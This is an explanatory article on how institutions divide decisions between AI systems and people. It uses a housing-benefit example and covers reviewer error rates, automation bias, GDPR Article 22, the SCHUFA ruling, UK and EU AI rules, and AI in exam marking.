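# Human oversight of AI decisions in institutions: AI as an aid and mandatory human review

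## What is the difference between using AI as an aid and requiring human review?

Human oversight of AI decisions means giving a person a part in decisions that an AI system helps to make. Schools use AI to mark essays, universities use it to flag suspected cheating, and public agencies use it to check claims, draft letters and recommend outcomes. These decisions can determine whether someone passes a course or can pay the rent, so institutions and lawmakers commonly want a person involved, though they differ on where in the process.

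Most of the discussion concerns two arrangements. Under *AI as an aid*, a person makes the decision and may use what the AI produces, ignore it, or compare it with their own judgment. Under *mandatory human review*, the AI proposes the decision, and a rule requires a person, the *reviewer*, to examine the proposal and approve or change it before it takes effect. The *AI output* is whatever the AI produces about a case, such as a score, flag, draft or recommendation.

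Using AI as an aid and requiring human review are separate measures, not a weaker and a stronger version of one safeguard. An office can adopt both, and an office that has adopted either may still be leaving its decisions to the AI.

### A decision as a chain

An institution's decision starts with evidence, such as an essay, a bank statement or a tenancy agreement. If the institution uses AI, the system turns some of that evidence into an output. A person may then judge the case. The decision takes effect when the letter goes out or the payment stops, and the person affected can usually appeal.

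AI can enter this chain before the decision itself. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, lists five roles for an automated system. It can make a decision, recommend one, give the decision-maker commentary on law and policy, supply a summary or preliminary assessment, or automate part of the fact-finding, for instance by matching an applicant's details against other databases. Even a summary can affect the outcome, because an officer who never opens an applicant's bank statements decides on whatever facts the summary contains.

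Human review can also come after a decision has been issued, and this may be the first time a person looks at the case. For housing benefit in England, *Housing benefit reconsiderations and appeals*, a guide from the housing charity Shelter, explains that the council must notify everyone the decision affects. They can ask the council to reconsider, appeal to a tribunal or complain to the Ombudsman. In Wales, Merthyr Tydfil Council's *Housing Benefit Appeals* gives claimants one month from the date on the decision letter to challenge the decision, after which a different officer looks at the case again. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in EU institutions, emphasises most the review that happens before an output takes effect, when a person can still prevent the harm.

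### One claim, four arrangements

Suppose Margaret Pugh, who is 74, applies to her council for housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes with their rent. She uploads the March and April statements for the same savings account, each showing about £9,000. The council's AI system mistakes them for statements from two accounts and adds the balances together. The £18,000 total puts her over the £16,000 at which entitlement normally stops, even though she is entitled.

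Suppose first that the council gives its officers an *optional summary*. The officer decides the claim and may open an AI summary of the file. If he reads the statements first, he sees the same account number on both, so the summary's £18,000 looks odd. If he opens the summary first, he expects £18,000, and two statements of £9,000 each seem to confirm it. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls the first order human-first, where the person makes a provisional decision before seeing any recommendation, and the second AI-first, where the person sees the recommendation before forming a judgement. A council can describe its AI as an aid without specifying which order its officers should follow.

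Now suppose the AI writes a *draft for approval*, which is a finished refusal letter for an officer to review. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* uses the common label "human-in-the-loop" for a process in which a person approves each decision before anyone acts on it, and "human-on-the-loop" for one in which people monitor a running system. Mrs Pugh's refusal can't go out until the officer approves it, but he first sees her claim as a refusal with a reason attached. To overturn it, he has to doubt the letter, open her file and find the duplicate account.

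In the third version the council runs *refusal with appeal*. The system refuses the claim overnight and the letter goes out. Nobody opens the file unless Mrs Pugh challenges the decision. She must work out from the letter, in time, that the council has counted her savings twice. Even if she wins, she may have run up rent arrears while she waited.

In the last version, *parallel judgement*, an officer decides the claim without seeing the AI output, the AI judges it separately, and any disagreement goes to a second officer. Here the first officer awards the claim and the AI refuses it, so the file goes to the second officer. The council pays for a full human decision on every claim, plus the second officer's time. If the first officer makes the same mistake as the AI, there is no disagreement to alert the council.

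Researchers sort these set-ups in a similar way. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) distinguishes AI that advises a human decision-maker, AI that acts as a peer whose judgement is combined with the person's by some rule (such as taking the more confident answer), and AI that decides under human supervision. The last category could include both a draft that an officer must review before it takes effect and a refusal that takes effect without waiting for review, which are very different for Mrs Pugh.

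### Three choices behind them

The four versions of her claim differ in who judges first, whether a refusal can take effect without human action, and how many cases a person examines.

| Arrangement | Who judges first | Can a refusal take effect without a human act? | Which cases a person examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional summary | Officer or AI, depending on what the officer opens first | No | All |
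| Draft for approval | AI | No | All |
| Refusal with appeal | AI | Yes | Only those that claimants challenge |
| Parallel judgement | Officer and AI, separately | No | All, with a second officer on disagreements |

Official classifications tend to look only at the middle question. *UK government publishes public sector guidance on automated decision making*, by the law firm DWF, summarises a 2021 UK government framework that separates "solely automated" decisions, which involve no human judgement, from "automated assisted" ones, where a system assists human judgement. The optional summary and the draft for approval both count as "automated assisted", although an officer with the summary can start from the evidence, while an officer with the draft starts from a refusal.

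In some legal systems, an official decision has no legal effect unless a person approves it. In Austria, a decision without the required approval and signature is void, as if the authority had never issued it, according to *Austria* (2026), a chapter on the country's law of automated administrative decisions. Such a rule ensures that a person approved the decision but does not establish how carefully they examined it, which legal tests of involvement try to determine.

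Where the law allows a machine to decide alone, one traditional limit is that the decision should generally involve no discretion. Australia's Administrative Review Council took this view in 2004, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman repeats it. A savings limit involves no discretion, but the system still wrongly refused Mrs Pugh because it had the wrong figure for her savings.

The choice between reviewing all cases and some is largely about staff time. Under *selective review*, a person sees only cases picked by risk, by the AI's own confidence or by chance. Housing benefit in England and Wales has had something close to this for years, at the evidence stage. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Local Authority Insight Survey* describes risk-based verification, which the department extended to all local authorities on a voluntary basis in April 2012. Each claim gets a risk rating, which determines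 how much it is checked. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, write that full or partial automation lets civil servants concentrate on atypical cases and on tasks that need judgement and empathy, so that their job comes to resemble a "process manager's". This depends on sorting the cases correctly. Mrs Pugh's claim would probably not look atypical, since savings above the limit are an ordinary reason to refuse.

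### A role and a step

"Aid" describes the part the AI plays in reaching a decision, while "mandatory review" describes a step the procedure must contain, so a process can have both, either or neither. An optional AI summary for a council officer is an aid with no review step, because the AI proposes no decision to review. If the AI also suggests decisions and a supervisor must approve any refusal it suggests, the council has both, because the officer uses the AI to reach a view and the supervisor must still examine the result. If the officer only has to check a decision the AI has drafted, the council has mandatory review without an aid in the proper sense, because the officer never forms their own decision. If the AI issues refusals itself and applicants can appeal, the process has neither.

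*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between a task layer, where people do the work with or through an AI system, and an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene in it. "User" and "overseer" are roles, and one person can hold both. This is common in a benefits office, where the officer who uses the AI's draft to get through his caseload must also stop it when it is wrong. The pressure to get through the caseload gives him a reason to rush that check.

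Calling a system an aid or requiring human review does not settle who decides in practice. An office may call its system an aid and give every officer full power to disagree, yet find that none of them do. The EDPS argues that when staff accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, which some researchers call "quasi-automation". The EDPS does not class every recommendation system as automated decision-making, but it proposes that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should oversee the system as if it were operating on its own. LOTI's *Humans in the Lead*, a 2026 guide for London councils from the London Office of Technology and Innovation, points out that human review is both a compliance task and a measure of whether a decision legally counts as "solely automated".

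The word "review" can be just as empty. Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner, argues in the opinion piece *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* that the phrase covers at least three safeguards: the reviewer can see what matters, has a proper way to verify it, and gives an approval that stays attached to the version the organisation uses. Hopkins illustrates the third with a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version, but the uncorrected draft reached the court. Mrs Pugh's officer could likewise spot the duplicate account and correct the file, and the original refusal could still go out.

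### Measuring a reviewer

A reviewer can fail by letting a wrong output through or by spoiling a right one, and each failure has its own measure. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer corrects. The *wrongful override rate* is the share of right AI outputs that the reviewer changes to a wrong decision. Say the AI drafts 1,000 decisions in a month, of which 50 are wrong. If the officers correct 30 of those 50, the catch rate is 60%. If they also turn 19 of the 950 right drafts into wrong decisions, the wrongful override rate is 2%. Neither number means much alone. An officer who approved everything would have a wrongful override rate of zero, and a catch rate of zero to go with it. (Whether review makes decisions more accurate overall depends on both rates and on how often the AI is wrong.)

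*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. It warns against judging reliance only by how often people agree with the AI. An officer who approves 98% of drafts might be careless, or might be carefully reviewing drafts from a system that is right 98% of the time.

Reliance on AI can be classified more finely when the person commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four possible results when the two answers conflict. If the person was right and the AI was wrong, keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. If the person was wrong and the AI was right, switching is correct AI reliance and keeping the first answer is incorrect self-reliance. Identifying any of these results requires a record of the person's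 first answer. An officer who is handed a finished draft leaves no such record, so when he approves a bad refusal, nobody can tell whether he abandoned a correct view or never formed one.

Several habits of mind affect these rates. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it missed, despite available evidence that it is wrong. The officer who approves Mrs Pugh's refusal with both statements open has followed the output. If she had attached a note saying that both pages came from one account, and the summary had left it out, an officer who never looked for the note would have missed what the system missed. *Prepare implementers to deploy your AI system*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), links the bias partly to overconfidence in the system's objectivity. Another cause it gives is that staff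 may worry that going against the system will create trouble over accountability or liability.

*Anchoring* is the influence that a number or proposal seen first has on a later judgement. A colleague's pencilled "£18,000?" on the file could have the same effect as the AI summary, even if the officer thought little of the colleague. Automation bias depends on the officer's regard for the source, whereas anchoring depends on the order in which the officer sees the information. An AI-first workflow exposes the officer to both.

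The opposite tendency is to distrust a good algorithm. Researchers often call this algorithm aversion. The ICO calls it automation-distrust bias and describes users who disregard a system's contribution because they are sceptical of AI in general, or who put too much weight on common sense and human expertise. Suppose the system had correctly found a second account that another claimant forgot to declare, and the officer dismissed the finding because "the computer always does this". This wrongful override would lead the council to pay money it did not owe.

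### What each arrangement asks of people

Making the summary optional relies on the officer being able to form his own view and keep it when a ready-made one is a click away. It also relies on him knowing when the summary deserves attention, because it can't help him if he wrongly ignores it.

Approving drafts is harder for the officer. Gaube and colleagues rank three ways oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In the first, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In the second, the person detects errors and decides whether to override them. In the third, which they call synergy, the person corrects bad outputs and trusts good ones well enough that the two together outperform either alone. Approving drafts requires at least error detection, on letters that mostly look alike and are mostly right. The officer needs time to open the file and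 enough knowledge to see the mistake. He also needs real authority to act on it, which the EDPS lists among the things that organisations wrongly take for granted, since staff may hold back from overriding a system for fear of the consequences if it later proves right.

Relying on appeals to correct wrong refusals moves the burden to the claimant. Mrs Pugh must read the letter, suspect an error, and have the confidence and energy to appeal within the time limit. The officer who then reopens her case must be willing to overturn a decision his own council has already sent.

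Parallel judgement requires less vigilance from the first officer, who decides the claim independently. It assumes that the officer cannot look at the AI output before deciding, even when busy, and that the person and the machine tend to make different mistakes. The second officer still faces a smaller version of the old problem, because if she can see which answer came from the AI, she may favour or dismiss it for that reason alone.

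## When does the law count a person's involvement as real?

Few laws mention any of the four arrangements that Mrs Pugh's council could have chosen. Most set a condition that a person's involvement must meet and leave the council to work out which of its procedures qualify. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 policies from around the world, including passed and proposed laws, official guidance, and documents about risk-assessment tools in American courts and child welfare. He sorted them by their main requirement. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means. Fourteen stress that a person must keep discretion over the outcome. Seven require human input to be "meaningful", because a person can take part in a decision without affecting it.

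None of those seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green found three recurring elements. The person must be able to disagree with the algorithm, which takes both competence and authority. They must also understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the output. Green doubts that people can reliably do any of this, but his three elements are still a good guide to what legislators ask for. Since he wrote, the UK has put the word "meaningful" into statute, and the EU has passed the AI Act, which was then only a proposal.

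### Limits on solely automated decisions

The best-known limit is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

Article 22 is worded as a right, but the EU's highest court treats it as a prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In all three cases the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

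So Article 22 doesn't require a council to review decisions before they take effect. The council can either involve a person, so that the decision is no longer solely automated, or fully automate the decision under one of the exceptions and offer human intervention afterwards. Involving a person takes the decision outside Article 22 and removes the extra duties to explain the system's logic, which makes it tempting to add someone who merely signs. European regulators anticipated this. LOTI cites guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, the group in which EU data protection authorities used to coordinate, that require human intervention to be meaningful and not a token gesture.

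In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists Article 22 among the legal grounds. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers they flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber said it would appeal.

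As the authority describes it, the Uber case is simple because the system acted and nobody checked its decision in time. Article 22's requirements are less clear when a person makes the final decision but nearly always follows the system's recommendation.

### When a score is already a decision

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates a score for how likely someone is to repay a loan and passes it to banks and other clients. A lender refused the applicant, whom the court calls OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied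 information and that its clients made the decisions.

One can argue that SCHUFA's score is a tool that only assists the lender, because SCHUFA lends no money and the lender is free to ignore the score. If the argument works, the calculation and the lending decision are separate acts, and Article 22 applies to neither, because the automated calculation decides nothing and a person makes the decision.

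The court rejected it by working through the conditions for Article 22 to apply.

1. *There must be a decision.* The GDPR doesn't define the word. The preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", and the court concluded that the concept was broad enough to cover the calculation of a credit score.
2. *The decision must rest solely on automated processing.* Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The court looked here at how the score came about, and not at what the bank did with it later.
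3. *The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects.* The German court that referred the case had found that lenders draw "strongly" on the score, and that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. On those facts, the score itself significantly affects the applicant.

All three conditions held, so producing the score was itself an automated decision. The person at the bank doesn't change that, because she gets involved only after the decision has legally been made.

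The CJEU also said that treating the score as a mere "preparatory act" would have left OQ unable to get an explanation from either SCHUFA or the bank. She could not have demanded one from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing, and the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

After SCHUFA, "the tool only assists" is a factual claim that evidence can refute. As a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders use it. A contract or user manual that leaves the choice to the lender doesn't change that finding. The UK regulator, the ICO, took a similar approach in its older guidance, *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR*. It told organisations to identify the step that "produces or overwhelmingly determines" the significant effect, and warned that the order of the human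 and AI steps is crucial.

Suppose Mrs Pugh lived in an EU country, and benefits officers there refused nearly every claim that their AI flagged as over the savings limit. On the court's reasoning, the flag could be the decision, and Article 22 would apply even though officers signed the refusals. There are two reasons for caution. First, the court was worried about a gap in protection in a case with three parties, whereas an authority that runs its own system can explain both the flag and the refusal. Second, officers who carefully check an accurate flag will also agree with it nearly every time, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that they deferred to it. The court took the finding of strong reliance from the German court and did not have to separate deference from well-founded agreement. A benefits authority would have to make that distinction, and its best evidence would be a record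 of what its officers checked.

### Permission with safeguards

The UK kept Article 22 after it left the EU, but later replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a change from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The ICO says people now have "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*).

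The text of the articles is short, and *Rights of the data subject*, the chapter of the UK GDPR that contains them, sets it out in full. Article 22A counts a decision as solely automated when it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. When a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to

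- give the person information about the decision,
- let them make representations about it,
- let them obtain human intervention, and
- let them contest it.

Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for sensitive information, such as health data. An organisation can base a solely automated decision on such information only with explicit consent, or if a contract or the law calls for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. Organisations also can't make such decisions if they justify their use of the data by "recognised legitimate interest", a list of purposes that the law approves in advance.

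These articles would allow Mrs Pugh's council to use refusal with appeal. The council would have to tell her about the automated decision and give her a way to reach a person. If her claim had involved a disability, it would probably be using health data, and the stricter rule would apply.

Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that define certain kinds of case as having or lacking meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to rule out rubber-stamping in benefit decisions, or to declare that a quick approval screen is enough.

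#### What the ICO looks for

Until there are such regulations, the most detailed account of "meaningful" is in the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (automated decision-making). It lists five things a person should do or have, though the list is not exhaustive. The table applies the list to the officer who receives Mrs Pugh's drafted refusal.

| What the ICO expects of the person | What it would take in Mrs Pugh's case |
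|---|---|
| Assesses the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | The officer sees the refusal before it goes out |
| Is able to influence the outcome | He can stop the letter or change it |
| Has discretion and authority to alter the decision | He can award the claim without anyone penalising him for disagreeing |
| Has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | He knows that the system can count one account twice |
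| Takes into account the relevant data and factors | He opens the March and April statements |

A council can arrange the first four in advance, through its procedures, job descriptions and training. The last depends on what the officer does with the particular file. If he approves the letter without opening the statements, the decision probably counts as solely automated, even though the council's written procedure is the same as it would be if he had read them.

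The ICO expects the person to apply these criteria every time they make a decision about someone. Spot checks are not enough, because the cases that nobody checks have no human involvement. If a council sends one claim in ten to an officer, its decisions on the other nine are solely automated. The council may still make those decisions, but it must give the claimants the Article 22C safeguards.

The person also has to be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while they can still change it. Designing the system or only typing in the data doesn't count. In the ICO's example of real involvement, a clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a certain number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning. The ICO also says that organisations should keep a record of how the person was involved.

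An earlier version, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, says more simply that a process isn't solely automated if someone "weighs up and interprets" the result before applying it. The new draft covers much the same activity but specifies the conditions that make it possible.

None of this applies unless the system is making a decision, and the draft leaves some room for argument about what counts as one. The ICO excludes systems that merely apply a simple rule set by a human, such as a shop's system that accepts some payment cards and rejects others. Humans also set the £16,000 savings limit, but the council's AI had to work out from Mrs Pugh's bank statements how much she had, and it got that wrong. This looks more like the evaluation of personal information that the ICO does count as a decision. Its examples include a system that uses profiling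 to evaluate whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay.

#### A draft, for now

The guidance still appears to be a draft. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the previous version will stay available until the new one is final, and the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. On 13 November, the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising.

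Organisations often misjudge whether their own decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded, as Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports, that many employers using such tools were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. This was a small group, and recruitment is not public administration. Still, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, as part of the background to the new guidance.

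### Duties to make oversight workable

Data protection law starts with a decision about a person and considers who made it, whereas the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, starts with the AI system. If the system's purpose is on a list of high-risk uses, the company that develops it (the "provider") and the organisation that uses it (the "deployer") both have duties, whether the system makes the decision alone or assists a person.

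The list is in Annex III. In education, it covers systems for admissions, for evaluating learning outcomes, for judging what level of education someone should receive, and for detecting prohibited behaviour in tests. In public services, it covers those that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The list therefore includes an AI that marks final essays and one that assesses claims like Mrs Pugh's.

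Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it, override or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. Being aware of this bias may not be enough to stop people from following a bad output.

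Article 26 requires deployers, such as a school or benefits agency, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support is a useful addition to the usual list, since even a trained officer with full authority can't review a case properly in 40 seconds.

Neither article contains a general rule that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where at least two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An agency could comply with both articles by having trained staff monitor a running system and intervene when something looks wrong. If the system refuses claims on its own, any requirement that a person review the individual case has to come from elsewhere, usually Article 22 of the GDPR.

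#### Preparatory tasks and checks on finished work

Some systems with an Annex III purpose escape the high-risk rules. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must do one of four things:

- carry out a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
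- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless there is proper human review;
- carry out a task that is only preparatory to an assessment.

Recital 53, in the Act's preamble, illustrates the pattern-detecting kind with a teacher. She marks the work first, then the AI compares her marks with her usual pattern and flags possible inconsistencies, such as an essay she marked more harshly than similar ones. The risk is lower because a person has already formed a judgement, and the tool can only prompt her to look again. If the AI proposed the marks and she reviewed them, it would be evaluating learning outcomes and would normally be high-risk. The AI might do much the same analysis in both cases, and the legal difference is the order in which the teacher and the AI work.

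The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which are always high-risk. This complicates the teacher example, because a tool that models one teacher's marking habits could be said to profile that teacher. The legislators evidently didn't think so, since they used it as their example, but a provider relying on the exemption would be wise to address the question.

The preparatory exemption will probably cause more arguments. Recital 53 mentions tools that index, search or translate files, which are easy cases. The AI summary in Mrs Pugh's office is harder. It adds up her savings, and that total determines whether she qualifies, so it can materially influence the outcome, even though its supplier could say that it merely prepares the file for an officer. The summary may also amount to profiling, since it evaluates her economic situation. The SCHUFA court was answering a different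 legal question, but it similarly rejected the label "preparatory" because the later decision depended too heavily on the earlier output.

A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) reduced the information the provider must register, but authorities can still request the assessment.

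#### When the duties start

The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the amended Article 113, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that falls under EU product safety law. The European Union said it postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26 or the Annex III entries.

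The wait can be longer for public agencies. A system that is already in use when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A benefits agency that installs a system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies.

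The amendment also softened the Article 4 duty on staff AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support it, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent and trained, so the softer wording matters most for staff who use AI outside the high-risk list.

### Rules that a person must decide

Other rules reserve the decision itself for a person. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal agencies, is the standard example. Under the 2021 version that Green quotes, decisions likely to have a "high" or "very high" impact required human intervention at specific points, and "the final decision must be made by a human". The government has since revised the Directive. The 2021 requirement depended on the likely effect on people's lives, and an agency could not avoid it by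 showing that an official was already involved somewhere in the process.

Italy's rule for public administration applies regardless of how much a decision affects someone. Under Article 14 of Law 132/2025, public bodies may use AI only to support their decision-making. The person keeps their autonomy and power to decide, and remains solely responsible for the measures and procedures in which the body used AI. An official therefore can't blame the system for a wrong refusal. This gives her a reason to check the decision, but it doesn't give her the time or information to do so.

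American courts have relied on a similar idea without a statute. Green describes two state supreme court cases, *Malenchik v. State of Indiana* and *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, about algorithms that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Both courts allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing, on the basis that judges kept the discretion to decide how much weight to give them. The Wisconsin court accepted that its state's tool was imperfect, and relied on judges to make allowance for that with each defendant. (Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, draws a comparable line for marking, where AI may not be the sole marker.)

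These rules have the advantage of clarity, because someone has to decide and everyone knows who it was. But it is hard to tell a decision from an approval. Mrs Pugh's officer "makes the final decision" whether he approves a drafted refusal or works out her savings himself before looking at the AI's answer. A rule that requires only that a human decide permits both. Canada's intervention points help because they can bring a person into the process before there is a finished draft to approve.

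The US federal government takes a broader approach in Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for agencies that use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test the AI before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators, and ensure suitable human oversight and accountability. People affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these requirements.

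"Principal basis" is similar to "draws strongly" in SCHUFA. Under either phrase, legal rules can apply to a system even though an official signs every letter. But in the EU, strong reliance can trigger a prohibition, while a US agency can rely on the AI as heavily as it likes if it follows the required practices. The memorandum's right to human review also comes after the decision, so it is closer to refusal with appeal than to mandatory human review.

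### What the tests leave unmeasured

Imagine two councils that use AI to draft benefit decisions. In both, trained officers with full authority open the evidence in every case and record that they did so. In each council, the AI gets 50 drafts wrong a month. Officers in one council correct 30 of them, a catch rate of 60%, and officers in the other correct five, a catch rate of 10%. The two councils are hard to tell apart on the ICO's five factors, because the factors concern what the officer is able to do and whether he considers the case. An officer who reads both of Mrs Pugh's statements but misses the shared account number has still been meaningfully involved, even though the decision is wrong.

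None of the provisions above sets a minimum catch rate or requires an organisation to measure its own. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and the US memorandum requires testing and monitoring of the AI, but an accurate system and a trained person can still make worse decisions together than either would alone. The omission of catch rates is understandable, because measuring an officer's catch rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong, whereas a court or regulator can establish from documents and interviews whether he had the authority to change a decision.

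The figure in the case law, that banks refuse loans in "almost all cases" after a low score, measures only agreement with the score, so it can make careful reviewers of an accurate score look as if they approve it automatically. Officers at another bank who reverse one refusal in five on a hunch would look independent, even if most of their reversals were mistakes. An organisation worried about Article 22 therefore has some reason to want its reviewers to disagree more often, whether or not they are right to.

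If the records that the ICO recommends include the AI's output, the officer's decision and what the officer looked at, a council can at least see how often officers change a draft and in which kinds of case. The records won't show errors that everybody missed. To check for those, the council needs to have a second officer decide a sample of claims again without seeing the first result, or to place known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, among the real cases and count how many its reviewers catch.

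## How do schools, exam boards and universities divide decisions between AI and people?

Exam boards checked markers' work long before they had AI, because two competent people can give the same essay different marks. They train markers on the same sample answers, monitor their marks statistically and send some scripts to a second person. An AI marker therefore joins a system that already has ways to measure disagreement between markers.

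Ofqual, England's exams regulator, wrote to exam boards in September 2023 to confirm that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules, which require human judgement in marking decisions (Ofqual, 2024). Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person", according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*. It was also concerned about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency in how AI awards marks. Ofqual updated the policy in July 2026 but described its regulatory approach as unchanged, according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

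The rule doesn't cover all marking by computer. Examiners can decide that "oxygen" earns the mark and choose which misspellings to accept, and a program can then apply their decisions to every script. Ofqual doesn't count this as AI, because people set the rules and the program can't depart from them. Language models don't work this way. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that Ofqual published in January 2026, Williamson argues that no current AI exercises academic judgement, even if its marks closely match an examiner's.

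How a marker reaches a mark matters even to students who reasonably care only whether the mark is right, because a method that works on current answers may fail when the answers change. A system that gives higher marks to longer essays may agree well with examiners, because good essays are often longer, until students find out and start padding. This is why Williamson considers agreement with human marks insufficient evidence that an AI's marks are valid.

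### Five ways to share the marking

Williamson compares five ways of using AI in marking. The risks in the table are hers, but she names gains only for full review and parallel marking. For the other arrangements, the table lists savings, which are the obvious reason to consider them.

| Arrangement | What an exam board could gain | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI marks everything, people check a sample | Most of the marking time | The board must prove that the AI is valid, reliable and unbiased, and experts don't agree on how much evidence is enough. One bad mark in the sample may mean re-marking every script. |
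| AI marks everything, a person reviews every mark | Data for research on AI marking | There is no efficiency gain. Reviewers may anchor on the AI's mark or approve it uncritically. |
| A person and an AI mark separately, large gaps go to review | No anchoring, and an extra check on human markers | The person who settles the gap must know the likely faults of both. Some groups of students may be flagged more often. |
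| AI marks most answers, people mark flagged ones | Much of the marking time | Different students' work is in effect marked to slightly different criteria. The flags may miss answers that the AI marks badly. |
| AI marks some assessment objectives, people mark others | Some of the marking time | The two marks may give credit twice for the same thing. |

An assessment objective is one of the skills a question tests, such as writing quality or argument. If an AI marked the writing and a person marked the argument, a well-phrased argument could earn credit for both.

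At least two of these arrangements seem to break Ofqual's present rules. If people check only a sample of answers, or only those that are flagged, the other students get a mark from the AI alone. Full review gives each student a human reviewer, but it may also break the rules, because Williamson writes that AI as a "sole or primary marker" would not comply. She discusses these cases as hypotheticals. Ofqual is more encouraging about using AI to check the quality of human marking.

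Her point about full review is arithmetic. If an examiner takes 12 minutes to mark an essay, a board with 10,000 essays needs 2,000 hours of marking. If an AI proposes the marks, examiners still have to read each essay and apply the mark scheme to check them, so the board pays for about 2,000 hours as well as the AI. If examiners take four minutes per essay, the board saves 1,333 hours, but probably because the examiners have stopped judging the essays for themselves.

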